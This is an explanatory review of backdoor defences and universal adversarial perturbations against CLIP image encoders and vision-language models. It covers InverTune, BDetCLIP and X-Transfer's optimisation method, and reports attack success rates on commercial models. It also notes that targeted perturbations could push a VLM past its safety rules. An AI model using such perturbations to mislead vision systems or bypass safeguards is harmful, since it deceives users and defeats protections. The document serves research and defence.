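InverTune, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, first identifies the attacker's target. It computes one pattern that makes the model misclassify images in general, without aiming for a particular class. If the model has a backdoor, the wrong labels tend to be the attacker's target. In a model backdoored by the BadCLIP attack with the target "mushroom", the pattern raised the number of test images labelled as mushrooms from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000.

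The method then recovers a trigger for that class, finds the neurons that respond to it most strongly, and fine-tunes only those neurons until they respond to triggered images as they do to clean ones. The whole process takes about two hours on one consumer GPU.

Sun and colleagues tested the repair against six attacks on OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP model. On ImageNet, the attacks succeeded 80% to 98% of the time before the repair and about 1% of the time or less afterwards. BadCLIP's success rate fell from 98.36% to 0.49%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. The repair also worked against two attacks designed to resist it.

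The method needs a target close to the attacker's. When the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong target, "bee", BadCLIP still succeeded 79% of the time. A near miss was enough, as "agaric", a kind of mushroom, cut the success rate to 1%. The team took its candidates from ImageNet's thousand classes and argues that one of them will usually be close to the attacker's real target. That may not hold for a target as specific as the cake caption.

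InverTune couldn't identify the target when only 0.01% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, but the backdoor worked just 1.3% of the time, so there was little to repair. This result doesn't show how InverTune would handle a strong backdoor at the same poisoning rate, such as the one Huang and colleagues produced by training from scratch. All six of Sun and colleagues' attacks fine-tuned a clean model.

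On a clean model, the recovered triggers for two classes worked only 0.06% and 0.17% of the time, and the repair reduced accuracy by less than a point. A user could therefore apply the repair without first proving that a backdoor exists. The near-zero rates don't support the cake claim, because InverTune's search penalises visible changes to the image and would have rejected anything like a cake pasted over a photograph.

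Jindal and colleagues tried a simpler repair. They fine-tuned the model on images that contain the recovered trigger but have correct labels, which requires some labelled data. This cut average attack success from 84% to 6%, and their controls show that using the right trigger mattered. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left attack success at 65%, and using a trigger recovered for the wrong class left it at 47%.

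### Screening images during use

Some users don't have the weights either, because they send images to a hosted model. BDetCLIP can still work if the service returns embeddings, but not if it returns only text, as a chatbot does.

For each class, BDetCLIP compares the image with two kinds of text written by a language model. One describes the class in detail, such as the shape and colour of a goldfish. The other names the class and then adds an unrelated sentence, such as one about a busy street. A clean image's similarity to the text changes noticeably between the two, but the similarity of an image with a trigger changes less, because the trigger has little to do with what any of the text describes. BDetCLIP adds up the differences over all classes and flags images with a low total.

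In Niu and colleagues' main tests on ImageNet, the AUC was between 93% and 99% for patch and Blend triggers, including clean-label versions. Checking 50,000 images took about three minutes, compared with more than ten hours for TeCo, the strongest older method on average. Against BadCLIP, however, the AUC was only 69%. Fine-tuning the model with CleanCLIP, an earlier defence, left the attack working 90% of the time but raised the AUC to 91%, so screening can be useful even after a repair that mostly fails.

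BDetCLIP might miss the cake pattern, since a cake is related to descriptions of cakes. Song and colleagues' method uses a different sign. They found that an image with a trigger lies close to the attacker's exact caption but far from other sentences with the same meaning, while a clean image lies close to all of them. Their detector paraphrases the caption the model has chosen and measures how far the image is from the paraphrases. They report that it outperforms earlier detectors on several datasets.

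The same comparison would be an easy way to test the cake. If the encoder simply processes the recovered pattern as a cake, the pattern should match "a cake with candles shaped like numbers" almost as well as it matches the original caption. A strong match to only the original wording would suggest that the model had memorised a link from the 798 copies.

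## Testing encoders with one perturbation for all images

An encoder with no backdoor can still fail on an image that someone has altered. Testing for this is usually slow, because each test image needs its own optimised change. X-Transfer, the method in the second paper by Huang, Erfani and their coauthors, produces one perturbation in advance, which a user can add to every image in a test set to see how far the encoder's scores fall.

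### Computing the perturbation

The perturbation $\delta$ should push every image's embedding away from its original position, in as many encoders as possible. For $k$ surrogate encoders $f_1,\dots,f_k$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{sim}\bigl(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\bigr)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le \tfrac{12}{255}$$

Under this limit, no colour value changes by more than 12 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The formula needs no labels or captions. It also compares embeddings only within each encoder, so it can combine encoders whose embeddings have different lengths.

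The optimisation makes one pass through ImageNet in batches of 1,024, which is about 1,250 steps. Each step moves every value in $\delta$ by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the similarity, then clips any value that exceeds the limit.

A perturbation computed on one encoder often exploits quirks that other encoders lack. Huang and colleagues therefore assembled pools of 16, 32 and 64 public encoders with varied architectures and training data. The pools could be far larger, since Hugging Face hosts more than 4,000 public CLIP models, according to the team's conference slides.

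Running 64 encoders at every step would be expensive, so the method uses only 4, 8 or 16 at a time, depending on the size of the pool. It chooses them with a rule for "bandit" problems, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines while playing them. Each encoder gets the score

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

and the highest scorers take part in the next step. $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity between altered and original embeddings, so it is high for encoders that the perturbation hasn't yet fooled. The second term favours encoders that have had few turns, where $n_i$ is the number of times the method has picked encoder *i* and $n$ is the total number of picks.

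Suppose there have been 400 picks. One encoder has an average similarity of 0.6 and has been picked 100 times, so it scores 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95. Another has an average of 0.3 and has been picked 20 times, so it scores 0.3 + 0.77 = 1.07. The second encoder is picked ahead of the first, even though it seems easier to fool, because its average is less certain.

With the pool of 16 encoders, computing the perturbation took 8.0 GPU-days when every step used all of them, 2.3 when each step used four, and 0.3 when each used one. Using one per step gave results about as good as the best from a fixed set of encoders.

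### Results on encoders outside the pool

Huang and colleagues measure damage by relative performance loss, which is the drop from the clean score to the attacked score, divided by the clean score. If accuracy falls from 70% to 25.6%, the loss is 44.4/70, or 63.4%. They call this the non-targeted attack success rate, but it isn't the share of images on which the attack worked.

The table gives average losses, in percent, for nine encoders that were not in any of the pools. Classification covers eight datasets, and the two retrieval tasks use COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

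| Perturbation | Classification | Finding an image's caption | Finding a caption's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method (C-PGC) | 51.6 | 43.8 | 35.7 |
| One surrogate | 48.4 | 42.3 | 34.5 |
| Pool of 16 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| Pool of 32 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| Pool of 64 | 75.6 | 71.8 | 65.8 |

X-Transfer beat the earlier methods on all nine encoders. Four of these, though unseen, are closely related to encoders in the pool of 64, with the same training recipe and data. The other five are a better test of transfer because they are OpenAI's own models, and none of the pools includes an OpenAI release.

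The averages also combine very different results across datasets. With the pool of 64, the loss was 97.8% on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in a hundred classes, but 57.1% on STL-10, which has ten classes and larger images. In one test on CIFAR-100, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 99.2% of the altered images "ray", the fish. Enlarging a tiny image leaves it blurry, which may make it easier for a sharp pattern to dominate. The ImageNet figure, 63.4%, is probably more relevant to someone vetting an encoder for ordinary photographs.

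Most of the improvement over a single surrogate comes from the pool of encoders rather than the bandit rule. When Huang and colleagues picked encoders at random from the pool of 16, the average loss was 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the bandit rule. Random selection thus accounts for 18.5 of the 20.8 points that the bandit rule gained over a single surrogate. Huang and colleagues call the random result significantly poorer and credit the reward measure as the main reason for X-Transfer's success, but they give no margin of error for the 2.3-point difference. Random selection would also save about as much computation as the bandit rule.

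The pool's benefit also depends on the loss. When the team combined the same pool and bandit rule with the more specialised loss from ETU, an earlier attack on CLIP, the average was 48.2%, slightly below the 49.8% that ETU reached with one surrogate. The choice of images mattered much less, since computing the perturbation on COCO instead of ImageNet still gave 65.4%.

### From encoders to written answers

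The team also tried the perturbation on four VLMs from 2023 that they had not used to compute it. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match those written by people. The middle columns of the table show the relative loss on COCO captions, in percent. The last two columns are for a targeted version, which pushes images towards a sentence the attacker chooses.

| VLM | Best earlier method | X-Transfer, pool of 64 | Targeted X-Transfer | Match to target text (BLEU-4) |
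|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.1 | 28.6 | 40.2 | 11.3 |
| LLaVA | 17.2 | 29.6 | 45.9 | 14.2 |
| OpenFlamingo | 22.9 | 53.3 | 70.7 | 17.8 |
| BLIP2 | 13.0 | 64.1 | 52.2 | 15.2 |

MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 use the same image encoder, yet BLIP2's loss was more than twice as large. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also share an encoder, and their losses also differ widely. The language model, its connection to the encoder and the image resolution may all affect the loss, so a test of the encoder can't replace a test of the finished VLM.

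Many of the altered captions are only partly wrong. For example, LLaVA described a photograph of a mountain river as "a book cover with a picture of a river and a building". To a person, the perturbation looks like buildings mixed with scraps of lettering.

The attack was less consistent on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. MiniGPT-4 lost only 4.0% with the pool of 64, while almost all the older methods caused larger losses, up to 8.7%. All four VLMs lost less on VizWiz with the pool of 64 than with the pool of 32. "Super transferability", the paper's name for transfer across data, domains, models and tasks at once, is therefore a fair description of the general pattern but not of every case.

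### Steering towards a chosen sentence

For the targeted version, Huang and colleagues maximised the similarity between altered images and a target sentence. They tested ten sentences, adding each to a dataset's classes as an extra option. With the pool of 64, the encoders matched 80.4% of images to the target on average. The rate was 100% on CIFAR-10 but 57.2% on ImageNet, where there are a thousand other classes.

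This is similar to what a planted backdoor does, but the earlier checks on data and weights wouldn't rule it out.

The BLEU-4 scores don't support the paper's claim that the VLMs' responses closely match the target text. BLEU-4 measures shared runs of up to four words on a scale from 0 to 100, and the averages with the pool of 64 were between about 11 and 18. It is a harsh measure for short captions because it gives little credit for a paraphrase. When the target was "A great white shark flying over a bridge", LLaVA answered "A shark is flying over a city", which keeps most of the meaning. But when the target was a threat to destroy the user's belongings, LLaVA described a cityscape with luggage and bags, so the attack seems to convey objects better than statements.

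In three of the four VLMs, targeted perturbations also damaged COCO captions more than untargeted ones did. Testing with both gives a better measure of how badly captions can fail.

### Patches and encoders trained to resist

Two other versions of the attack drop the limit of 12/255. One penalises the total size of the change (its L2 norm) instead of capping the change to each colour value. The other pastes a patch over part of the image and penalises the patch's area.

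Average classification loss rose as the pool grew, from 74.0% to 82.9% and 89.7% for L2, and from 49.9% to 55.9% and 96.0% for patches. Huang and colleagues take this as more evidence that larger pools help. However, they also relaxed the penalties as the pools grew. The weight on patch area was $3\times10^{-5}$ for the pool of 16, $2\times10^{-5}$ for 32 and $1\times10^{-5}$ for 64, and the L2 weight fell from 0.025 to 0.015. The larger pools could therefore produce larger changes, and the paper doesn't report how large the final ones were. The patch result rose from 55.9% to 96.0% when the penalty on patch area was halved. A patch that covers most of the picture would make any model fail, and that failure wouldn't show a weakness in the model.

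This also affects how to read the results on defences. The usual defence is adversarial training, which generates perturbations during training and teaches the model to resist them. TeCoA (2023) fine-tunes CLIP this way using ImageNet's labels. FARE (2024) needs no labels and is designed to keep the embeddings close to the originals. Huang and colleagues tested versions trained on perturbations of up to 2/255.

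| Encoder | Loss, 12/255 limit (%) | Loss, L2 (%) | Loss, patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 13.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 |
| TeCoA | 6.6 | 27.0 | 95.8 |

Both encoders resisted a perturbation six times larger than those used in their training. The patch results show that this resistance has limits, but they can't show whether a small patch would overcome it.

A low loss in the first column is only weak evidence that an encoder is robust, though a high loss is strong evidence of a weakness. No pool contained an adversarially trained model, so the optimisation never had to overcome one. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that an attack fitted to both the image and the model cut FARE's ImageNet accuracy from 74.5% to 17.4% with a change of only 4/255. That is a relative loss of 77%, compared with 5.9% from X-Transfer's universal perturbation on the same dataset.

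Relative loss can also make a robust encoder look better than it is, because it ignores the encoder's lower score on clean images. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 68.9% on clean images, while the robust encoders FARE and TeCoA scored 53.4% and 47.6%. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also found that robust CLIP does worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests of natural variation. The scores under attack are worth comparing as well as the losses.

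### Stronger encoders since 2025

FARE and TeCoA make an already trained model more robust. Wang, Xie and colleagues instead trained an encoder, ΔCLIP, on adversarial images from the start, using about a billion image-text pairs from the web. Its ImageNet accuracy under the 4/255 attack was 60.0%, compared with 42.5% for the strongest TeCoA model and 35.4% for the strongest FARE model. Its clean accuracy was 74.8%, close to that of OpenAI's models. ΔCLIP is a larger network than the other two, so the training method may not account for all of the difference in robustness.

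In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made a fairer comparison by testing LLaVA with several encoders of the same size. They attacked each complete system with full access to its weights and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The scores are averages over two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four question-answering datasets (accuracy, in percent).

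| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarially trained on web data | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

The third encoder is better than FARE on every measure and loses little performance on clean images, though a VLM that uses it still gets most answers wrong under attack. Adversarial training of the rest of the VLM raised the attacked scores to 43.5 and 30.2. The same training made results worse when the encoder was ordinary CLIP, so the encoder has to be robust first.

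Malik and colleagues found that an ordinary CLIP encoder can be defended without retraining. Adding random noise to each image before the encoder processes it raised performance under attack to levels comparable with the robust models. This still worked when the attacker knew about the noise and optimised over many noisy copies, but not against a fully adaptive attacker with complete access. None of these tests used X-Transfer's perturbations, and they concern only images. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses the text encoder with LEAF, a fine-tuning method that makes it more robust without losing the performance of a robust image encoder.

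### Commercial models

Companies that sell VLMs seldom disclose which image encoder they use, so it isn't obvious that perturbations computed on CLIP would affect their products. Later studies show that such perturbations can, but the evidence is much stronger for perturbations made for one image than for universal ones.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) made the first large claim about universal perturbations in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, reporting success rates of up to 80% on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 with a targeted method that uses CLIP as its only surrogate. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested that method in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* and got 17.9% on GPT-4o, 21.1% on Gemini 2.0 and 10.9% on Claude. The models and targets were different, and the 80% was a best case, but the gap is large enough that the 80% is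 a poor guide to typical results.

Lu and colleagues' own method did better. For each of 100 target pictures, they computed one perturbation from 20 images and tested it on 30 others. It succeeded 61.7% of the time on GPT-4o, 56.7% on Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% on Claude. They counted a success when another model rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered image and the target above 0.3, which is a lenient threshold. The average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.27, and only 9.9% of its descriptions contained all three of the target's keywords.

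Lu and colleagues also tested perturbations made for particular images on new ones. Those from FOA-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 93.0% of the time with the images they were optimised for and 3.3% with new images. High success rates for tailored perturbations are therefore almost no evidence of how well universal ones work.

With that caution, tailored attacks have high success rates on recent models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 image pairs on commercial models in August 2026. Its attack succeeded 61.4% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. The attack allowed changes of up to 16/255, a third more than X-Transfer, and two of its five surrogates were not CLIP models. *Adversarial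 Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports similar rates on earlier Claude versions, 69.2% on 4.6 and 76.5% on 4.7.

Simple filters helped only somewhat. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues on six commercial models, JPEG compression reduced the attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and DISCO, a neural network that cleans images, reduced it to 58.7%.

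Neither Lu and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues included X-Transfer in their comparisons. Its results on VLMs from 2023 don't establish whether today's products are vulnerable to it.

### Publishing ready-made perturbations

Huang and colleagues released their perturbations as X-TransferBench, a free software package that also includes scripts for standard tests, along with perturbations from the older methods. According to their project page, applying a perturbation to a batch of images takes a few lines of code.

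They argue that developers need to see the weakness and build defences before safety-critical systems depend on CLIP. A shared collection also makes results comparable and lets a small team test an encoder without spending GPU-days on optimisation.

The same convenience helps an attacker, who no longer needs the expertise or the hardware. The perturbations can work without querying the victim's system, so its owner sees no suspicious traffic. Developers can't quickly fix the encoders already in use, and adversarial training often takes five to ten times as much computation as standard training, according to Wang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues themselves note that targeted perturbations could serve as starting points for attacks that make a VLM ignore its safety rules.

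Withholding the files would not have stopped a skilled attacker, since the surrogates are public and the version needing the least compute took 0.3 GPU-days. A published pattern is also easier to recognise than a private one. The case for release seems stronger for the ordinary perturbations, which only cause errors, than for the targeted ones. The team blurred some of the targeted perturbations in the paper because they contain offensive imagery, but the package includes the targeted perturbations from the experiments. A tester could learn much of the same from harmless targets.

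A developer can train an encoder to ignore a fixed collection of published perturbations without making it any more robust to new ones, so a good score is better evidence of robustness if the tester also computes a fresh perturbation.
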